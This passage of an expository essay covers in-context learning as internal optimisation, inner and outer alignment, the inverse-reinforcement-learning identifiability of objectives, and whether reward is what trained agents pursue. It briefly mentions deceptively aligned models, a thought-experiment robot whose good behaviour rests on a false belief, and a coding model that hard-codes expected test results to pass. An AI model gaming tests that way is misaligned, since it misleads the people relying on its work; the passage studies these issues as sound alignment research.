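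To learn how the network computed these predictions, Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small models trained to read a given quantity from a network's internal activity. On problems with four coefficients, a probe could recover the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ from about the seventh layer and the least-squares coefficients from about the twelfth, which is the order in which a calculation would need them. Probes recovered the sum much less well from a network trained on one fixed rule, which does not need to infer the rule from its input. However, a network may not use the information that a probe can recover from it.

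### Learning to predict sequences

Those experiments rewarded networks directly for learning from examples. Language models mostly learn to predict the next token, from text that need not be arranged as worked problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each sequence began with a random list of numbers, and a random matrix, different for each sequence, turned each item into the next with some noise. A network could not store the matrix in its weights, so it had to estimate it from the items so far.

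They hypothesised that the network builds a small regression problem out of the sequence and solves it over successive layers. An early layer would have to bring consecutive items together, since a regression example needs an input and its answer in one place. In a trained seven-layer transformer, a probe could read the previous item from the first layer's output almost perfectly, while items further back were much harder to recover. When the experimenters hid part of each item, so that good prediction required a longer history, the first layer brought together more items.

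Later layers should then reduce the error step by step, and probes could read the next item more accurately from deeper layers and longer sequences. The prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers closely matched those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The experimenters had tuned the algorithm's settings to predict well, not to imitate the network, which makes the match more convincing. In a simplified six-layer network with linear attention, they could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention unit with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy. However, they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as optimisation.

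The best evidence may be a mistake that the trained networks make. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them ordinary regression problems, with inputs and answers in alternation (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on). Errors rose briefly at the start, as also happens in large language models, then fell as examples accumulated. The hypothesis explains the rise, because a first layer that joins every item to the next one correctly joins x₁ to y₁ but also joins y₁ to x₂, which creates a false example. With n real examples there are n − 1 false ones. Performance improved considerably when the experimenters trained a separator token to go between examples.

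A well-known rival account explains in-context learning through induction heads, a two-layer mechanism that Olsson and colleagues identified in 2022. The mechanism finds earlier places in the input that resemble the current one and predicts whatever came next there. If "Rosa Klein" has appeared once, it predicts "Klein" after the next "Rosa". On this view, the network retrieves from the input and doesn't fit a rule.

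Von Oswald and colleagues agree about the first layer, which in an induction head also joins each item to its predecessor, and disagree only about what happens afterwards. Retrieval relies on softmax to pick out the best match, but replacing softmax attention with linear attention in any single layer after the first made little difference when each item was a long list of numbers. Retrieval also works badly on long lists because close matches become rare. Its error generally grows exponentially with the length of the lists, while least squares is affected far less. This is a good reply for random lists of numbers, which never recur exactly, but retrieval may be enough for text, where names and phrases recur all the time.

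### Recognising a task or inferring a new one

A network that meets only a few tasks in training can store them all and identify which one produced the current data. Suppose training uses two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the network sees red, red, blue. The first urn is nine times as likely to produce these draws, so a predictor limited to the two urns gives red a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A predictor that starts with equal weight on every possible mixture gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. If the balls really come from a new urn that is 60% red, the first predictor's probability for red will usually approach 0.9, and further draws will not correct it.

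*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares trained transformers with both types of predictor on urn, linear regression and classification tasks. It calls the predictor that knows only the training tasks "memorising" and the other "generalising". The networks behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they often generalised at first but lost this ability as training continued, even though their training loss was still falling.

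The explanation they propose is a trade-off between loss and complexity. The log odds that a network memorises are

γ × t^(1−α) × ΔL − C

where t is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. With invented values of α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and C = 10, memorising takes over after 10,000 steps. Doubling C, as more tasks to store might do, delays this to 40,000. The model has three fitted parameters, including one that sets the weight of complexity. With these, it predicted the networks' outputs very well, including in conditions not used for fitting, and explained about 97% of the variance in linear regression. It describes outputs only, on sequences from the training tasks.

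Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the inside of two-layer transformers they had trained on sequences that moved among ten states. Each sequence's transition probabilities came from one of K fixed tables. When K was below about 94, the networks memorised the tables. Above that, they learned to handle sequences from new tables, but up to an estimated K of 7,000 they would go back to memorising if trained for long enough.

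The two behaviours used different circuits. In memorising networks, the second layer averaged information from the whole sequence into a summary that identified the table. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the summary of a sequence from one table while the network was reading a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first table. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because changing the summary changed the predictions as expected. In generalising networks, an induction head found earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged what had followed them.

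These averages are also the transition probabilities that best fit the sequence, if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual next state. The generalising network therefore minimises an empirical risk by counting. It does not need to compare candidates, just as the direct formula in the earlier regression example gave the slope of 2.6 without comparing any.

Which circuit a network ends up using depends partly on timing. Slowing the growth of the induction head, without altering what the network could compute, roughly doubled the number of tables at which generalisation began. Of 64 networks trained on 94 tables and differing only in their random starting point, some formed an induction head early in training and others never did. Whether a network recognises old tasks or infers new ones can therefore depend on chance.

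### Bayesian inference and implicit weight updates

Another account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The network starts with a prior over tasks, updates it on the examples, and predicts from the posterior. Bai and colleagues credit Xie and colleagues with an early version of this account for language models. The account conflicts less with risk minimisation than with gradient descent, with which it is often contrasted. Under squared error, the posterior mean has the lowest expected loss under the posterior, so a Bayesian predictor gives the same outputs as one that minimises that loss. In the noisy regression tasks, ridge regression with the right penalty gives the Bayesian prediction by minimising a penalised loss on the examples.

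Some researchers have called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian, since the memorising predictor is the best one for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the assumed starting beliefs, and that a preference for simple solutions can make generalising the rational choice. If those beliefs could be chosen freely, calling a network Bayesian could be as empty as saying that a bottle cap minimises a loss. Their model is more informative because it had to account for 11 training runs with only three numbers. A network without enough capacity will still depart from the Bayesian answer, as the shallow transformers of Akyürek and colleagues did.

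Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a description that applies to every transformer block. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a token without the examples and A(C, x) its output with them, and let W be the first set of weights after the attention layer. Removing the examples and changing W by

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

leaves the block's output exactly as it was. In a case with single numbers, let W be 2, and let the examples raise the attention output from 3 to 4. The next layer receives 8. Without the examples, a weight of 2⅔ would give the same 8. The examples therefore act like a small weight update, although the computer never calculates one. As the examples arrive one at a time, the successive updates take the form of gradient descent.

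The gradient-descent form means little by itself, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, because any series of changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitable series of losses. If a weight goes from 5 to 7 to 4, it has taken a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −2w and then another on 3w. The equivalence also holds for random weights and for prompts that contain no task, so it cannot show that training produced a learner. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, the implicit update is a gradient step on squared error, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. Dherin and colleagues also report that the implicit updates closely track ordinary fine-tuning in experiments with linear functions.

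### Minimisation over actions

The evidence so far concerns rules for prediction and does not bear on planning.

Early work trained agents on many tasks at once. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues gave a network with memory a series of unfamiliar bandit problems and mazes. The network received its past actions and rewards as input and kept its memory across attempts at the same task. After training, with its weights fixed, it could explore a new task and then exploit what it had found. On small bandit problems it came close to algorithms designed by specialists, but it fell behind on the largest, which had 50 machines. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate the records of other agents as they improved. The transformer then improved on new tasks in the same way, without any change to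 its weights. As in the dispute over bandit agents, good results like these show that a network adapts but leave open whether it compares the actions available to it.

The puzzle game Sokoban gives better evidence. The player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make a level impossible, so looking ahead helps. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019) trained a recurrent network on the game with no built-in simulator or search. The network solved more levels when it had a few extra steps of computation before its first move, which would not be expected of a fixed set of reflexes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) probed such a network for the direction in which it would later push a box off each square. They could read off whole routes before the agent moved, and the routes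 improved with more computation. When they wrote a different route into the network's activity, the agent often followed it.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of this type builds its routes. Some of its weights encode how a move changes a position, which amounts to a partial model of the game. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so an alternative can take over. This is planning in any ordinary sense, but it is closer to growing and pruning a few routes than to listing complete plans and scoring each one. Whether it fits the formula for an internal risk minimiser therefore depends on how broadly one reads "candidates" and "estimated loss".

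Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Leela normally combines the network with a hand-written search, but they examined the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. They selected positions that a weaker network got wrong. Disturbing the network's activity on the square where Leela would move on its next turn made its choice of the current move unusually worse. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network therefore uses information about later moves to choose the current one, at least in tactical positions like these. The experiment did not establish how many lines of play the network considers or whether it compares them.

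### How far the findings reach

These tasks are very different from language. Gibson and colleagues' sequences had ten states, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that their own data lack the deep hierarchical structure of text. Games have clear rules and a definite goal, which makes a plan much easier to recognise. The one-layer result covers an architecture that nobody uses for a language model, although researchers later tested its predictions in deeper networks.

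In *MESANET*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built the minimisation into language models by designing a layer that solves a penalised least-squares problem at every token. The layer finds the linear map that best turns the keys so far into their values, with less weight on older tokens, and applies the map to the current query. It uses a standard numerical method that can run for more steps on harder sequences. They trained models of 140 million, 440 million and one billion weights on text. At all three sizes, the models predicted held-out text better than recurrent competitors and transformers with the same basic design, but needed more computation for each token. Transformers remained better at recalling specific items from the input.

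This is evidence that in-context minimisation is useful for real text, but not that ordinary training discovers it, because the designers built it in. The layer's loss is also narrow, measuring only how well keys predict values, both of which come from weights set by outer training. A model can minimise this loss perfectly thousands of times in a paragraph without having any objective for what the paragraph should achieve.

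Results from ordinary language models are mixed. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) put examples in the prompt of LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. The two procedures changed its output probabilities differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples. This counts against a close match between in-context learning and ordinary training. It is weaker evidence against the small-scale findings, in which the network adjusts a much simpler model represented in its activations without changing its own weights.

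Other evidence suggests that models retrieve tasks they already know. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. A model that fitted a rule to those examples would have done much worse. Yet *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by Wei and colleagues, found that when every label was reversed, large models tended to follow the reversed labels while small ones kept to the usual meanings. Large language models can apparently either retrieve a known task or fit a rule to the examples, depending on the prompt. No published work has found a least-squares solver of the MesaNet type in a large language model that was not built with one.

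The most detailed evidence of planning in a language model concerns rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted one for "green", the line ended in "green". The model thus shaped the earlier words of the line to suit an ending it had already represented. The researchers did not, however, identify a quantity that ranked "rabbit" above "habit".

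## A model's objective and its policy are different things

Evidence about how a model chooses its words, such as the rhyme experiment, may reveal little about the model's objective, because an objective and a policy are different types of thing. An objective assigns a number to an outcome or a whole policy. A policy maps observations to actions and does not rank outcomes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) write a reward function as R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for a state, an action and the state that follows. They write a policy as π(s), a distribution over actions for each state.

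Suppose a robot moves among three rooms and can go left or right in each, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies. A reward can be any number, so there are infinitely many reward functions, and at least one of the eight policies must result from infinitely many of them. Getting from a reward function to a policy also takes knowledge of where the doors lead and a way of comparing routes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the mapping from a reward function R to a policy π a planner, p, and writes p(R) = π. The planner includes all of an agent's rationality and biases.

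### Four objectives

Hubinger and colleagues give an example with a button and a lamp. In training, pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Suppose developers train a robot in this room, and their intended goal is to give people light to read by in the evening. The training objective might be a reward of 1 each time the lamp comes on. This already differs from the intended goal, because the robot would earn the reward even in an empty room.

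The internal objective is the criterion, if any, that the trained robot uses to rank its options. It might be the light from the lamp or the number of button presses. The behavioural objective is the one that the robot's behaviour appears to optimise. If the robot presses the button as often as it can, an observer could name either light or presses as the behavioural objective.

Developers specify only the training objective, either by writing it down or by training a separate model to supply it. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the outer alignment problem is the gap between the intended goal and the training objective, and the inner alignment problem is the gap between the training objective and the internal objective. Rewarding light in an empty room is an outer alignment problem. If the robot's internal objective is the number of presses, the problem is one of inner alignment, and a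 better reward function might not solve it.

### What outer training selects

Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between the training objective and the internal objective in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

O_base is the training objective and O_mesa is the internal objective. In the second line, a network with weights θ adopts the policy that scores highest on its internal objective. In the first line, outer training selects the weights whose policy scores highest on the training objective. The internal objective does not appear in the first line, so it affects the selection only through the resulting policy.

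Suppose that an episode allows 20 presses and that outer training compares three networks. The first has lamplight as its internal objective, the second has button presses, and the third has saving energy. The first two press the button 20 times and score 20, while the third scores 0. Training rejects the third network but cannot separate the first two by their scores. The choice between them has to depend on something else, such as the random starting weights or gradient descent's bias towards simple networks.

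A person looking at the same training data could work out that the reward is for light, because it arrives ten seconds after the press, when the lamp comes on. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the environment therefore contains the information needed to tell the two objectives apart. This information may not help, because training selects the network on its output alone.

Both lines are idealised. Gradient descent usually stops short of the best weights, and the second line assumes that the model finds the best policy for its internal objective. A more general second line would be

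π_θ = p_θ(O_mesa, b_θ)

where b_θ stands for the model's beliefs and p_θ for its planner, which may be a poor one. Outer training then selects a combination of objective, beliefs and planner according to the behaviour they produce together. A fault in one can make up for a fault in another.

Developers can make training act on the internal objective more directly. In one design that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, a network learns to predict the reward, and a hand-written planner uses its predictions to choose actions. Training then corrects wrong predictions, even those that happened to lead to good actions. The network may still predict badly in situations unlike those in training, because the training data are compatible with many different predictions about them.

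### One objective, many policies

A delivery robot whose objective is to arrive as soon as possible must choose between a bridge and a road. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed and the robot has to turn back. The road always takes 20. A robot that thinks the bridge has a 20% chance of being closed expects that route to take 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes, so it takes the bridge. A robot that thinks the chance is 50% expects 25 minutes, so it takes the road. The two robots may have the same objective and differ only in the traffic records they have received.

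The choice of route also depends on computation, because a robot without time to evaluate both routes may take the first one it finds. If the probability of closure is exactly one third, both routes have an expected time of 20 minutes, so the objective does not determine the choice.

Agents with the same reward function and the same beliefs can follow different policies, even before any error enters. Skalse and colleagues analyse three standard types of policy. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest expected reward. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × A), where A measures the action's advantage and β how reliably the agent picks the better one. If two actions differ in value by 1, this policy picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 5. A maximum causal entropy policy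 maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

### One policy, many objectives

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified degeneracy as a key difficulty, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour because every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as much as possible from worse ones. This rules out the zero reward, but a wide separation is not evidence that the agent has that particular objective.

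Less trivial reward functions can share a best policy too. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes nothing, as with the spam filter's costs. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found another family of harmless changes. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential. Then add to the reward for each move from s to s′ a bonus that the course notes *Inverse RL* write as

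F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate, a number that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The discounted bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no choice the agent makes can alter that total.

For example, suppose a robot goes from a hall through a corridor to a kitchen, where it earns 10 and the episode ends. There is no discounting, the corridor has a potential of 4, and the other rooms have a potential of 0. The potentials add 4 to the reward for entering the corridor and subtract 4 from the reward for leaving it. The trip to the kitchen still earns 4 + (10 − 4) = 10, and walking from the hall to the corridor and back earns a total of 0. Someone who looked only at the reward for entering the corridor might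 conclude that the robot's objective was to be there.

A bonus of 4 for entering, with no deduction for leaving, would change the best policy. If the episode had no time limit, the robot could collect more reward by walking back and forth forever than by going to the kitchen. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward design to such bonuses. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, only potential-based changes preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

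Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is used for. Skalse and colleagues let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate and g(R) be what somebody wants to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. For instance, somebody who only wants the best policy in the environment where the data came from can use any reward function that has the same best policies there as the true one.

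In the lamp example, f is the robot's policy while the button works, and g is its policy after somebody cuts the wire. Lamplight and button presses, as objectives, give the same f but different g. After the cut, a robot whose objective is lamplight would look for another way to turn on the lamp, while one whose objective is button presses would go on pressing. A short film of the robot after the cut might therefore show which objective it had, though no amount of film from before the cut would.

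Varying the environment is therefore a good way to test an objective. Armstrong and Mindermann report a result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal policies in a sufficiently rich class of environments removes the ambiguity, apart from harmless rescaling. Another approach relies on agents whose choices are partly random, because the frequency of each choice indicates how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch take this approach in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, where the randomness comes from entropy regularisation. However, the observer has to know how random the agent is. If a Boltzmann-rational agent picks one of two actions 73% of the time, the actions' values may differ by 1 if β = 1, or by 10 if β = 0.1.

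### Inferring the goals of an imperfect planner

Both approaches assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its objective into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. He may enjoy having a ticket, he may want money and overestimate his chances, or he may want to get rid of his money. Each explanation combines a goal with a way of pursuing it, and each fits his behaviour.

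Their first theorem is that any policy is compatible with any reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs the given policy whatever reward function it receives. So even knowing exactly what someone would do in every situation doesn't narrow down their possible goals, unless one assumes something about their planner.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a policy does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. No pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces, because anyone who has the pair can compute the policy. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as that limit allows. In one, the planner ignores rewards and the reward is always zero. In another, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy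 does and 0 for anything else, much like the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

A sensible account of a person's goals and biases can also be altered by negating the reward function and making the planner negate its input before using it. The two negations cancel, so the behaviour stays exactly the same, and the description is barely longer. Simplicity therefore does not distinguish between a person who wants something and is fairly good at getting it and a person who wants the opposite and is very bad at getting it.

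The sensible account is probably more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture, and their results about simplicity hold only for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short. They conclude that inferring goals requires normative assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake, that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about each other's wishes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

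An assumption about the planner doesn't have to be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far an agent can depart from each standard model of behaviour before the inferred reward function becomes faulty.

These results also create a problem for the behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues define as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. That objective isn't unique unless someone specifies the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who knows only the policy, but developers also have the weights. A network that ignores its objective should differ internally from one that uses it, even if nobody can yet reliably tell them apart, so inspecting the network can provide evidence that its behaviour cannot.

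### A good policy from a bad objective

Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose internal objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans and scores well in training, although its objective has nothing to do with cleanliness. They call this suboptimality alignment, in which a model with the wrong internal objective behaves well only because of some defect in its reasoning or knowledge.

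To illustrate what happens as the robot's beliefs improve, suppose that it can vacuum the floor, burn the papers on the desk or do nothing. The table gives invented numbers for the amount of stuff it expects each action to destroy.

| The robot's beliefs | Vacuuming | Burning papers | Doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming and burning both destroy matter | 50 g | 20 g | 0 g | Vacuums |
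| Vacuuming only moves dust into a bag | 0 g | 20 g | 0 g | Burns the papers |
| Burning only turns paper into ash and gas | 0 g | 0 g | 0 g | No preference |

When the robot learns where the dust goes, its beliefs become more accurate but its behaviour gets worse. When it learns what fire does, it no longer has a reason to burn the papers, but this gives it no reason to clean. Its internal objective is the same in all three rows. A robot whose objective was a clean room would benefit from learning the same things, for example by emptying the bag before it overflowed.

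Outer training tends to preserve the false belief because it helps the robot's score. If the robot learned the truth during training, its score would drop, and further training would change the weights until the robot cleaned again. Those changes might correct its objective or restore the false belief. Once outer training ends, it can no longer do either.

The defect can also be a lack of time or computation. Hubinger and colleagues give another example, which they think may be more realistic. A simple strategy and a complicated one both serve the model's internal objective, but only the simple one also does well on the training objective. The model behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated strategy. It needs no false belief, and unlike a deceptively aligned model, it is not behaving well in order to get through training. Both examples are thought experiments, so they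 show that good behaviour can depend on a limitation, but not how often it does.

### Does the internal objective predict more?

One objection is that the behavioural objective may be the only one anybody needs. A tree grows as if it were maximising the sunlight on its leaves, and this description is useful even though the tree compares no options. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends this way of describing systems, which he calls the intentional stance. Similarly, a model trained to play a game may act as if it were maximising its score, on new levels as well as old ones, whether or not it searches.

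Knowing a model's internal objective may also not be enough to predict its behaviour. Suppose an agent plans with a learned model of a game and chooses the moves with the highest predicted score. On an unfamiliar level, the learned model's predictions may be nonsense, and the agent will then play badly even though its internal objective is still the score.

Knowing the mechanism at least indicates where to expect trouble. If an agent compares predicted scores, its play should get worse where its predictions do. An observer who knows only that "it plays for a high score" can't tell when that description will stop being true. Similarly, "it keeps the room clean" predicts everything the cleaning robot does in training, then fails without warning. Predicting that the robot will stop cleaning when it learns where dust goes requires knowing both its beliefs and its internal objective, which is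 to minimise the amount of stuff. That objective alone would not have predicted cleaning. If an agent's beliefs and surroundings change little, the behavioural objective may be all that an observer needs, and it is much easier to obtain.

### Reward and what a trained agent pursues

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, reinforcement learning will mostly not produce reward optimisers. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The essay argues that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening some kinds of behaviour than as a statement of what is good. It addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

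Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the resulting updates strengthen computations about those things. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the updates. It has never been rewarded for pressing the button, so training has not strengthened a tendency to press it. If the robot plans how to get rubbish into bins, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen button-pressing at the expense of tidying.

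The argument depends on what happened in training. Turner accepts that if a robot pressed the button by accident early in training, it would become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it.

Turner also argues that training can select agents for high reward without producing agents that pursue it, just as evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. For example, an agent might be rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal that is also the only red object. As with lamplight and button presses, reaching the goal and reaching red objects then earn the same score, so training selects for both equally.

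The evolution example shows that selection for something does not always produce an agent that pursues it, but it does not show that reward optimisers are unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues use the same example but call it an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny. They also note that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA existed. A language model, by contrast, can be trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already contain computations about reward that the updates can strengthen. In his essay, Turner acknowledges that he had not analysed the effect of such pretraining.

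In some cases, theory guarantees that an agent will maximise reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states, until even a distant reward affects what the agent does now. Turner replies that these guarantees do not carry over to real-world agents, because they require the agent to try every action at least once, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

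According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent with a built-in planner that maximises predicted reward is a clear example. A policy gradient method could also produce a network that itself contains a reward-seeking algorithm. The RL² networks used past rewards to decide what to do next, but that alone does not make them reward optimisers in Turner's sense, because in a bandit problem the reward and the task are the same thing.

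A model that finds an unintended solution is not necessarily pursuing reward. A coding model that writes the expected test results into its program, instead of solving the problem, gets a high reward for bad work. It may have learned to pass tests, or to satisfy whoever checks its work, and the reward itself need not play any part in its choice. To find out, researchers would have to give the model a task where passing the tests and earning reward require different actions, and see which it pursues.

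The dispute arises partly because reward is expected both to provide signals for updating and to be what an agent tries to achieve. De Font Reaulx separates these two demands in slides on reward in natural agents. A reward function can provide the signals in outer training without being what the trained model tries to achieve. Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise and should ask what a model learns from each reward. This seems right for the methods that Turner's essay covers. But if an agent plans to maximise predicted reward, choosing its reward function still means choosing its objective.

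### Networks without a separate objective

Some networks may have no internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that outer training need not produce a model that optimises. The threshold spam filter, for example, contains no costs. Only the first line of their formula applies to such a network: training chose the weights because the policy scored well. The intended goal and the training objective still exist, and an observer can still describe the behaviour as serving some objective.

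People who doubt that networks search explicitly expect most networks to be like this. A network might also be harder to classify because it applies one criterion when it plans a route and another when it chooses words. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a model which searches will have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

Cutting the lamp's wire would not always reveal whether a robot has an objective, because a robot that keeps pressing the dead button may rank its options by the expected number of presses, or may only have a habit. To tell these apart, an experimenter could move the button to a shelf that the robot can reach only by stacking boxes, which it has never had to do before. A robot that ranks its options by expected presses should stack the boxes if it can work out that this would help, but a robot with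 only the habit should not.

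## How a policy can fall short of the objective it serves

A robot that ranks its options by expected button presses could still fail to reach the button on the shelf, perhaps because it never considers stacking the boxes or because it expects them to collapse. Its policy would then fall short of its objective, even though the objective hasn't changed. A policy's regret is how much worse it performs than the best available policy under the same objective. Regret can be large even when a model has exactly the objective its developers intended.

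### Too few cases

For example, a model that handles prescriptions at a pharmacy might minimise loss, as its developers intended. Checking a prescription against the patient's other medicines incurs a loss of 1. Skipping the check incurs a loss of 1,000 if the medicines interact dangerously, which happens in one case in 500, and no loss otherwise. The risk, or expected loss, is therefore 1 for always checking and 1,000/500 = 2 for always skipping.

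The model has no access to the true rate of interactions, so it estimates the average cost of each option from records of 100 past cases and picks the option with the lower average. The chance that none of the 100 cases contains an interaction is 0.998^100, or about 0.82. Skipping then has an average recorded cost of 0, so the model skips the check, which carries twice the true risk of checking. A single interaction in the records would raise the average cost of skipping to 10, and the model would check. The model therefore chooses correctly only when its records overestimate the cost of skipping by a factor of at least five.

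Adding records lowers the chance of the wrong choice, but slowly. Skipping looks better whenever the records contain fewer than one interaction per 1,000. With 1,500 records, this means none or one, although the average number is three. The probability of none is about 0.05 and of exactly one about 0.15, so the chance of the wrong choice is still about 0.20.

The chance of an error does not fall steadily as the number of records grows. With 999 records it is about 0.14, because one interaction is enough to make checking look worthwhile. With 1,001 records one interaction is no longer enough, and the chance rises to 0.41. With 10,000 records it is about 0.005. The model's arithmetic is correct in all these cases, and any error comes only from the sample.

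### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

Maier and colleagues dispute what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. Their argument uses the standard split of a rule's excess risk into three errors, and they apply it to outer training. Applying it to a procedure inside the trained model is an extension of their argument, but the algebra stays the same, because it needs only a set of candidates, an estimated loss for each, and a choice:

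R(â) − R(a*) = [R(â) − R(ã)] + [R(ã) − R(a_C)] + [R(a_C) − R(a*)]

R is the true expected risk. a* is the best rule of any kind, and a_C is the best among the model's candidates. ã is the candidate with the lowest estimated loss, and â is the one the model returns. From left to right, the brackets contain the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error.

Suppose a code on each prescription identifies the dangerous interactions. The best rule is to check only the prescriptions with the code, which has a risk of 1/500 = 0.002. A model that can learn only "always check" or "always skip" has a risk of at least 1, so its approximation error is 0.998. If its 100 records contain no interaction, it skips every check, which adds an estimation error of 1. Its optimisation error is zero, because skipping does have the lower average loss on those records. The errors add up to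 1.998, the difference between the model's risk of 2 and the best rule's risk of 0.002. Allowing more rules would reduce the approximation error but could increase the estimation error.

The approximation and estimation errors are never negative, but the optimisation error can be, although Maier and colleagues call all three nonnegative. If the pharmacy model runs out of time before comparing the averages and falls back on checking, then R(â) is 1 and R(ã) is 2. The optimisation error is −1, which exactly cancels the estimation error. With more time, the model would make a worse choice. Developers rely on the same effect when they stop training early because they expect further minimisation to fit accidents of the sample.

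Optimisation error can't be negative if it compares losses on the data used for the minimisation, as it does in the UBC course notes and in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026). Maier and colleagues measure it on true risk, where it can be negative and cancel other errors, so their claim that a single nonzero error is enough to make the assumption false is not strictly correct. Their conclusion still holds, because the total error can't be negative and the errors rarely cancel exactly.

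### Errors from training and errors from the prompt

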